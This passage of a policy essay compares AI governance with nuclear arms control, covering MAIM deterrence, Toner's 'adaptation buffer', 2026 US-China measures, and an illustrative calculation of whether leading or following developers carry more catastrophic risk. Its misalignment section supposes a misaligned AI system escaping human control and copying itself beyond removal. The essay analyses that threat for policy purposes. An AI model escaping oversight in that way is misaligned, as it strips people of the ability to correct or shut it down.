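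Such a dispute would take place between nuclear powers whose arms control agreements are weakening. Perry World House notes that New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic forces, expired in February 2026 without a successor. It doubts that the old treaty system could work among three nuclear "peers", now that China is expanding its arsenal. If an AI dispute led to nuclear war, the harm would depend largely on the size of each arsenal, as it would have in the Cold War.

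MAIM describes a real incentive, since neither Washington nor Beijing would readily accept the other gaining a permanent advantage. But it is likely to be considerably less stable than mutual assured destruction, which had a clear trigger and left each side able to retaliate. Under MAIM, governments would have to judge a rival's research and perhaps attack it early.

### Using the lag to build defences

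In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Helen Toner criticises the other half of the strategy, the effort to deny AI to rogue actors. Toner, an analyst at Georgetown University and former OpenAI board member, accepts that advanced AI could help terrorists hack a power grid or release a pathogen, and that a single attack could be catastrophic, but she disagrees about the remedy.

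She starts from the fact that any fixed level of AI capability gets cheaper even as the frontier gets more expensive. Export controls can therefore limit how many countries build clusters of hundreds of thousands of chips, but they can't stop someone from setting up eight in a basement.

Toner illustrates the problem by imagining that the amount of uranium needed for a bomb shrank every year. Inspectors could at first watch the enrichment plants, but eventually they would have to watch anyone with a large enough plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. The controls would become both more intrusive and less effective over time.

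Toner would treat the lag between frontier models and widely available ones as an "adaptation buffer", a limited period in which society knows what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare. Governments could help power and water companies rebuild their security, and developers could put the best models into defensive software before attackers have anything similar. Her suggestions for guarding against pandemics include screening DNA orders, monitoring disease and stockpiling protective equipment. She is not a specialist in either field and offers these only as examples.

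Project Glasswing was a private version of the same idea, since Anthropic used its lead to let the owners of important software fix it first. Toner would also lengthen the buffer by delaying public release or forecasting dangerous capabilities earlier.

Forecasting can give defenders much of the time they need to prepare. If *F* is the time between a reliable forecast and the first frontier model with the capability, and *L* is the lag before others can obtain it, defenders have *F* + *L* to prepare. With a lag of six months, a defence that takes four years requires a forecast three and a half years before the first such model. RAND's analysts expect the hardest of their biological defences to take more than four years. Toner judged in 2025 that this lag had already begun for AI that helps novices create known pathogens, but a four-year programme started then would not finish until 2029.

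Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, make a broader argument for resilience in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They want policy to focus on limiting the damage from attacks and accidents, whoever has the models. Nonproliferation, they argue, would leave a few companies in control of AI, so a single failure could affect everyone who depended on them. They also point out that a model asked to write a persuasive email cannot distinguish a marketer from a fraudster. Email filters and other defences outside the model can often do more to prevent misuse than the model's refusals.

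Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread slowly because organisations take a long time to change. They are probably right about hospitals and government offices, but this slowness may give attackers an advantage. A criminal can use a new open-weight model the day it appears, while a water company may need years to replace its software.

### When defences come too late

"Superintelligence Strategy", by Hendrycks and colleagues, proposes letting a technology spread widely if it mainly helps defenders, and restricting it if it helps attackers and the harm could become catastrophic. Its case for restrictions rests on the difficulty of defending against some attacks. Browsers such as Chrome get frequent updates, but power grids and water systems may run old software for decades because they can't stop for repairs or because the software's maker no longer exists. In biology, a new pathogen could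 spread before anyone had made a vaccine, and many viruses still have no cure. The paper compares these difficulties with the American attempt in the 1980s to build a shield against nuclear missiles, which cost a great deal and never worked well enough to make the missiles useless.

Toner concedes part of this. A new technique could suddenly make models that are already public much better at hacking, leaving hardly any buffer. If several dangers arrived within a few years, she writes, "I don't particularly like our chances." She also excludes AI takeover from her argument, because people have long experience of adapting to dangerous tools but none of dealing with machines smarter than themselves.

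In practice the two positions are closer than they look. Toner supports delaying dangerous releases, and Hendrycks and colleagues want safeguards that would be useful during the delay. They differ mainly over whether denial can last. Denial probably can't last for hacking, so a year of delay does little good unless someone uses it to repair software.

Denial is more likely to work in biology, though a government worried about a pandemic would do better to control synthetic DNA than to track every small group of chips.

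### The Foreign Affairs essay

A September 2026 essay in Foreign Affairs, which the Azerbaijani news site Minval republished in Russian, criticises the nuclear template more generally. Some proposals would copy the Non-Proliferation Treaty, such as the suggestion by Haydn Belfield, a researcher at Google DeepMind, that only states with good enough domestic regulation should have powerful chips. OpenAI's Sam Altman and others want an inspection agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. A third set of proposals, which includes MAIM, would use arms control and mutual vulnerability to stabilise the race between the United States and China.

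The essay's first objection is that all these proposals make the nuclear record look better than it was. South Korea and Taiwan gave up early weapons programmes under heavy American pressure, including threats to withdraw military support. Libya also yielded to years of pressure, while Argentina and Brazil changed course after becoming democracies. Determined governments that could withstand the pressure, such as those of India, Israel, Pakistan and North Korea, got the bomb anyway. Even the nuclear powers were slow to cooperate, and China and France joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty only in 1992.

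This history partly supports Hendrycks and colleagues, who also rely more on pressure from the leading states than on international institutions. But the pressure worked best on governments that needed American protection. Russia and North Korea don't want it, and a doomsday cult has no government to pressure.

Luck also played a part in avoiding nuclear war. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, a Soviet submarine came close to firing a nuclear torpedo at American ships. An American spy plane also strayed into Soviet airspace, and the United States sent fighters carrying nuclear weapons to escort it. If luck helped mutual assured destruction last, the fact that it lasted is weaker evidence that MAIM would last too.

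Digi24's *Bomba atomică nu este un model pentru guvernarea IA* reports that the essay also raises familiar differences, such as the ease of copying AI models and the role of private companies. Recent incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta alarmed Washington, but according to the essay they are too ambiguous, and too far from most people's lives, to produce lasting pressure for oversight.

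In *We Don't Let Companies Own Nuclear Weapons. Why AI?*, Ivo Daalder, a former American ambassador to NATO, draws the opposite conclusion from the role of companies. He points out that no private company may own nuclear weapons and that an elaborate international regime governs civilian nuclear technology. He argues that if AI may be as dangerous as its developers believe, governments should control it as they control nuclear technology.

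His version of the analogy is more useful than a comparison of states because it focuses on the companies, though no regulator could take back weights they had already published.

### What governments did in 2026

On September 25, after a summit between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping, the United States announced a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" with China, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). Beijing's statement used the name "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The two governments planned to hold their next exchange by November.

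Four days later, Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. According to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026), the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company. It is voluntary, and no court can enforce it.

The dialogue treats the two leading states as the source of risk, and the accord treats American companies as the source. Neither includes Russia, Iran or North Korea, which is reasonable for accidents in frontier development, since so far these have come mostly from the companies that signed the accord. An incident channel could also help prevent the misunderstandings that make MAIM dangerous, provided each government learns about an accident quickly enough to report it.

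But Moonshot, DeepSeek and Z.ai did not sign the accord, so it does not cover their decisions to publish weights, and the dialogue covers those decisions only if Beijing chooses to raise the subject. Neither measure does much to stop a small group with a downloaded model and a laboratory, or to protect a water company with old software.

### Where the nuclear division still helps

Nuclear experience is most useful for reducing the risk of war between the leading states. These states have a few identifiable decision-makers, large data centres that satellites can see, and a shared interest in avoiding war, so hotlines, notifications and inspections have some chance of working. Toner, who opposes indefinite nonproliferation, thinks the chip features that Hendrycks and colleagues suggest might help verify an agreement between Washington and Beijing.

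The use of AI in nuclear forces is a good place to start. Perry World House thinks it may offer more room for agreement than other questions about AI or nuclear weapons. According to the Modern War Institute essay, Washington and Beijing have both committed more than once to human control over nuclear decisions. Russia has been more ambiguous and reportedly keeps a semi-automatic Soviet system for retaliating if its leaders can't communicate. North Korea announced in 2022 that it would launch automatically if an attack endangered its command system. A state far behind in AI can therefore still make nuclear war more likely by giving a machine control of its warheads, and an agreement between only the two AI leaders would not cover that risk.

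Governments would misdirect effort if they applied the nuclear division to everything else. Officials who judged danger by national chip counts would spend too much time looking for large data centres in Iran and too little on owners of vulnerable infrastructure, suppliers of synthetic DNA and companies that publish model weights. They might also put off regulating their own developers until they had an agreement with rival states.

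In *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy*, a nuclear policy podcast, LaRoche and Panda (2026) argue that governing AI at home is harder and more urgent than building international frameworks. The two tasks are connected, because Washington needs the legal power to stop an American company from starting an uncontrolled intelligence recursion before it can promise Beijing that none will.

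## Leaders or followers: a worked calculation

The known accidents so far have come from leading developers, but anyone who gets a capability later could exploit old software and slow biological defences. A short calculation can combine these facts and show what determines whether leaders or followers account for more of the risk. Its inputs are illustrative values that nobody has measured, and its results are not estimates of how likely a catastrophe is.

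### Five leaders and twenty followers

Suppose that *k* leaders reach a dangerous level of AI capability, and each then has a chance *q* of causing a catastrophe in any one year. Later, *m* followers reach the same level. Defenders have used the lag to prepare, so each follower's chance is *q* × *d*, where *d* is the share of the danger that remains. If the defences achieve nothing, *d* is 1. Each leader's chance stays at *q* because the leaders have moved on to newer capabilities, which nobody has prepared for and which the calculation treats as equally dangerous.

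If failures are independent, the yearly chance that at least one leader causes a catastrophe is 1 − (1 − *q*)ᵏ. For the followers it is 1 − (1 − *qd*)ᵐ. With five leaders and *q* at 1%, the leaders' chance is 1 − 0.99⁵, or 4.9%. With 20 followers, the results are:

| Share of danger left (*d*) | Leaders together | Followers together |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.9% | 18.2% |
| 0.5 | 4.9% | 9.5% |
| 0.25 | 4.9% | 4.9% |
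| 0.1 | 4.9% | 2.0% |

When *q* is small, the leaders' chance is close to *kq* and the followers' chance is close to *mqd*. The *q* cancels out, so the followers' chance is higher roughly when *m* × *d* is greater than *k*, which here means *d* above 0.25. The approximation is still close when *q* is 20%, where the exact threshold is 0.27.

People disagree about *q* more than about anything else in the calculation, so it helps that *q* cancels out. Someone who puts *q* at 1% and someone who puts it at 0.01% can still agree on whether leaders or followers account for more of the risk.

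The number of followers matters as much as the defences. With 100 followers, the threshold for *d* falls to 0.05. Releasing an open-weight model could easily create more than 100 holders, but most would have neither the wish nor the means to do serious harm, so not all of them should count towards *m*.

### Small arsenals as a small *d*

The same rule gives the familiar answer for nuclear weapons. There are two superpowers and seven other nuclear states, so *k* is 2 and *m* is 7. The seven have 1,725 warheads between them, an average of 246 each, while the superpowers average 5,231. If harm is proportional to warheads and all nine states are equally likely to fire, *d* is 246 / 5,231, or 0.047. Then *m* × *d* is 0.33, far below 2. The seven would need about 1,500 warheads each to match the superpowers' combined total. North Korea has 60, one for every 174 the superpowers have.

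For nuclear weapons, *d* scales down the harm a smaller state could do, whereas in the AI calculation it scales down the probability that a follower causes a catastrophe, but the effect on expected harm is the same. The nuclear *d* was small without anyone having to build a defence, and it stayed small as long as the smaller states' arsenals did. A follower who downloads a leader's weights gets the leader's capability, so for AI *d* starts near 1 and someone has to lower it.

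### How much a head start lowers *d*

Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, models what happens when a company gives selected defenders a model before the public. The head start works only if the defenders finish deploying their protection before attackers find a substitute for the model and before the company releases it. Suppose defenders deploy at an average rate of *μ* per year, attackers find substitutes at a rate of *λ*, and the release comes after *τ* years. If both waiting times are random with constant rates, the chance that the defence is ready in time is

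*μ* / (*μ* + *λ*) × (1 − *e*^(−(*μ* + *λ*)*τ*)).

Commey's baseline for *λ* is 0.95, so attackers need a little over a year on average. If the release comes after six months, a defence that takes three months on average is ready in time 74% of the time. A defence that takes six months is ready in time 52% of the time, and one that takes two years, 18%. If timely defences are perfect and late ones useless, *d* is 0.26, 0.48 or 0.82 respectively when the followers arrive. Only the three-month defence gets close to the threshold of 0.25, though late defences would still lower *d* afterwards.

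Withholding a model can even raise *d*, because it delays only those who can't get a similar one elsewhere. A government agency or large criminal group may steal weights, copy a model through distillation or use a foreign one, while a small company defending itself may be unable to do any of these. In Commey's baseline, 61% of sophisticated attackers would have a substitute after a year, compared with 50% of ordinary defenders.

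This doesn't mean companies should publish everything. Opportunistic attackers have even fewer alternatives than defenders, so a public release helps them most, and nobody can reverse it. Commey compares four release policies and finds that each is best for some set of inputs.

### Fixed and relative thresholds

How far *d* can fall also depends on whether the harm has a fixed or a relative threshold. An attacker needs only a certain level of skill to meet a fixed threshold, but to meet a relative one must outmatch defenders who may have newer models.

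If the threshold is relative, the leaders' progress lowers *d*, provided they use their better models for defence. If the threshold is fixed, *d* falls only when someone repairs or protects the target. Pilz and colleagues add that a lead in capability may stop helping defenders in fields where models approach a ceiling on useful performance. Leaders could then still run more copies of their models than an attacker could, but each copy would be no more capable than the attacker's.

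*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that multiplying the same factors for every danger obscures important differences between misuse, misalignment, organisational failure and competition. The formula is more useful when we apply it to each danger separately.

### Biological misuse

Biological misuse mostly has a fixed threshold. If a model can guide a group through making a contagious pathogen, it can still do so after better models appear, and the pathogen is no less contagious. Better models might help develop a cure, but Pilz and colleagues doubt that even a very capable protein predictor could easily find one for a toxic agent designed with a somewhat weaker model. Other defences lower *d*, but the slowest take years and the lag is only months, so *d* would probably still be close to 1 when followers reach the threshold.

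The number of followers is harder to judge. Very few groups have a laboratory and want to start a pandemic. If there were just two in the world, they would outweigh five leaders only if *d* were above 2.5. It could be that high, because *d* can exceed 1 when a follower is more dangerous than a leader to begin with. Such a group could be more dangerous than a company that blocks dangerous questions, because it would be trying to cause a pandemic with a model whose safeguards it had removed.

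Followers therefore probably account for more of the risk from biological misuse than leaders do once an open-weight model can give enough help. Nobody has publicly shown that an open-weight model can do so, and until then the leaders' safeguards matter most.

### Cyber misuse

In hacking, the kind of threshold depends on the target. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (Murphy and Stone, 2025) distinguishes "leading-edge" organisations, such as Google, from "trailing-edge" ones that run old software with few security staff. It cites work by Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe, who found that extra investment by both sides tends to help attackers when investment is low and defenders when it is high. An attacker needs only one flaw that the defender has missed. But a piece of software that doesn't change has a limited number of flaws, so a defender who searches hard enough may find nearly all of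 them.

For leading-edge organisations the threshold is therefore largely relative, and attackers don't necessarily have the advantage. *Cybersecurity AI* (2025) reports contests in which AI agents attacked and defended the same kinds of machines under identical conditions. When defenders also had to keep their services running, the success rates of attack and defence did not differ significantly. *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales* (2025) finds that the chance of a breach depends strongly on the relative speed of attackers and defenders. Defenders can improve their position by adding delays, for example by requiring a person to approve risky actions.

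*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) takes the opposite view, that open-weight models favour attackers. The contests don't settle this, because both sides started at the same time, whereas defenders in real companies often take weeks or months to install a fix that already exists.

That delay turns a relative threshold into a fixed one, because an old model can still exploit an unpatched flaw. Murphy and Stone cite a British government survey in which only 32% of businesses had a policy of installing security updates within two weeks, and only 40% used two-factor authentication.

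For illustration, suppose that those 32% reduce the danger to themselves to 5% of its original level and the other 68% don't reduce it at all. Then *d* is 0.32 × 0.05 + 0.68, or about 0.70, far above the threshold of 0.25. About 79% of businesses would have to be that well prepared for the leaders to outweigh the followers again.

This calculation treats a bakery and a power company as equally important. A catastrophe would probably have to come through power, water, hospitals or finance, so the risk of one depends on how quickly the owners of those systems can repair them. Attacking many of them at once might also take more inference compute than most followers have. Followers probably account for more of the risk of ordinary attacks than leaders do, but it is much less clear whether they account for more of the risk of a catastrophe.

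The value of *d* may also differ between countries. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) suggests that well-resourced defenders may gain from frontier AI while trailing organisations and states fall further behind. In that case, *d* could be low in the United States and stay high in countries that get the best defensive models late or not at all.

### Misalignment

If a follower's misaligned AI system tries to escape human control, the leaders will usually have stronger models that can help find it and shut it down. The capability a system needs to escape therefore depends at least partly on the capabilities of other systems. The first system able to escape would probably come from a leader, though, and no stronger model would be available to stop it.

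This argument assumes that leaders can trust their own models. If they can't, those models may be useless for defence, as Pilz and colleagues point out. But the leaders' models would then be a greater danger than the followers', because they are more capable and more numerous. Leaders therefore account for most of the risk whether or not their models are trustworthy, though the total risk is far lower if they are.

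The main exception is a leader that recognises a model as uncontrollable and doesn't build or use it. This lowers the leader's *q*, but as training gets cheaper, more and more others could build a similar model, and eventually one of them might. A long pause by the leaders would also let followers catch up, leaving defenders with a smaller advantage. If an escaped system could copy itself so widely that nobody could ever remove it, the threshold would be fixed after all, and every new holder would add to the risk.

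### War between the leading states

A war between the United States and China needs its own term. It takes two governments, and its probability doesn't rise in a simple way with the number of developers. If *w* is the yearly chance that rivalry over AI leads to a catastrophic war, the chance of at least one catastrophe of any kind is

1 − (1 − *q*)ᵏ × (1 − *qd*)ᵐ × (1 − *w*).

If *w* is 1%, again only as an illustration, the total is 7.7% when *d* is 0.1 and 23.0% when *d* is 1. Counting *w* as part of the leaders' risk has about the same effect as adding a sixth leader, so it raises the threshold for *d* from 0.25 to 0.3.

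Better software and more vaccines would do little to lower *w*, which depends on how the two governments treat each other and how many nuclear weapons they have. A policy such as threatening to sabotage a rival's data centres might even lower one term and raise another.

### What the calculation leaves out

Failures are unlikely to be independent, because developers train their models by similar methods and often build on one another's work. In the extreme case, they would share a single flaw, and either all of them would fail in a given year or none would. The chance of at least one catastrophe would then fall from 4.9% to 1% for the leaders and, with *d* at 1, from 18.2% to 1% for the followers. The number of followers would no longer matter, and leaders would pose the greater risk whenever *d* was below 1.

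The truth is presumably between the two extremes, so correlation makes the leaders' share of the risk larger than the simple rule gives. Correlation is less reassuring than the lower percentages make it seem, because a flaw in every model would also affect the models defenders use.

Followers also differ in how careful they are. Suppose 19 of the 20 have a *d* of 0.05, but the last is so reckless that its *d* is 5, which means a 5% chance of catastrophe each year. The followers' combined chance is then 5.9%, more than the leaders' 4.9%, and most of it comes from the reckless one. An average may not reveal such a case, so governments need to know who the least careful holder is as well as how many holders there are.

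Leaders' risks aren't fixed either. In *Racing to the Precipice*, closer competition makes developers take more risk, so *q* may rise as rivals catch up. But if leaders stopped at the same capability level, the defences would protect against them too. Twenty followers would then be about four times as dangerous as five leaders, whatever the value of *d*.

A leader could also cause a catastrophe before any follower arrives. With *q* at 1% and a lag of six months, the chance of this is about 2.5%, which barely changes the result. If a capability were so dangerous that *q* was 20%, the chance would be 43%, and the leaders would be the main concern even if nobody was preparing defences. The simple rule is therefore least reliable for the most dangerous capabilities.

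Finally, the calculation counts only sudden events. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* separates existential outcomes that follow a catastrophe from those that don't, such as a gradual and permanent loss of human power. A yearly chance for each developer is a poor way to describe a change that builds up across an economy.

### Published divisions of the risk

Researchers have mostly classified AI risks by cause, and much less often by who is responsible. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) lists many earlier classifications, including one that divides the risks into malicious use, an AI race, organisational risks and rogue AI. Such classifications don't show how large each risk is, but a few works give numbers.

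| Source | What it divides or estimates | Result |
|---|---|---|
| *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* | Causes, assuming an existential catastrophe due to AI has happened | Misaligned AI 50%, war and misuse 10% to 12.5% each, other 20% |
| *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* | Misaligned, power-seeking AI only, by 2070 | About 5% |
| Saeri and colleagues | 24 types of risk, 2025 to 2030 | Dangerous capabilities 21.5%, weapons and cyberattacks 21.0%, competitive dynamics 16.6% |
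| Bengio and colleagues | Malicious use, malfunctions, systemic risks | No probabilities in the summary |

In their 2021 *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios*, Sam Clarke, Alexis Carlier and Jonas Schuett asked 135 researchers to assume that AI had led to an existential catastrophe and to say how likely each of several scenarios was to have caused it. The figures in the table are medians from the 75 who replied. If we assign misaligned AI and war to the leaders and misuse to the followers, the leaders' share is about five times the followers'.

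That assignment is rough, since a misaligned system could also come from a follower and a leading state could misuse AI. The replies also varied widely. For every scenario, at least one respondent gave a probability of 70% or more, and the median confidence in the answers was only 2 on a scale from 0 to 6. The survey predates the current open-weight models, which might have changed some answers about misuse.

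In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith put the risk from misaligned AI alone at about 5% by 2070. With more optimistic or pessimistic inputs, the result ranged from about 1% to 40%. He left out catastrophes in which AI gives too much power to the wrong people, so we can't use his figure to compare misalignment with misuse.

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) asked 272 experts about the following five years, assuming that nobody takes further measures against AI risks. The figure for misuse for weapons and cyberattacks was slightly higher than the one for misalignment, at 21% against about 17%. We can't add these figures or treat them as shares, because the categories overlap and the outcomes are probably correlated. For instance, an AI-assisted bioweapon could count under both dangerous capabilities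 and weapons.

The experts also rated how responsible different groups were for dealing with each risk. They gave the highest ratings to developers of general-purpose AI, governments, regulators and standards bodies, and at most moderate ratings to users and the general public. Saeri and colleagues defined responsibility partly as the ability and duty to reduce a risk, so a leading developer can be rated highly responsible for a danger that followers would cause.

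The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) considers it uncertain whether attackers or defenders will gain more from AI in hacking, so *d* is uncertain in one of the most important cases. The report also judged that AI systems of the time lacked the capabilities for a loss of control with no clear way to regain it. Its evidence dates from before December 2025, so it doesn't cover the attack on Hugging Face.

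Other experts reject the usual categories. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), one respondent considered companies' unethical use of AI the most pressing current danger. Another thought slow damage to society mattered more than rogue AI.

The two surveys with figures for both misuse and misalignment differ partly because they define disaster differently. Saeri and colleagues count any event with more than a million deaths or $100 billion in losses as catastrophic, and the second threshold is only ten times the estimated cost of NotPetya. A follower with a borrowed model could plausibly do that much damage. Permanently ending human control is much harder. The 2021 survey covered only existential catastrophes, and its respondents gave misaligned AI far more weight than misuse. The higher we set the bar for a catastrophe, the larger the leaders' share of the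 risk is likely to be, though a deadly enough pandemic is the main exception.
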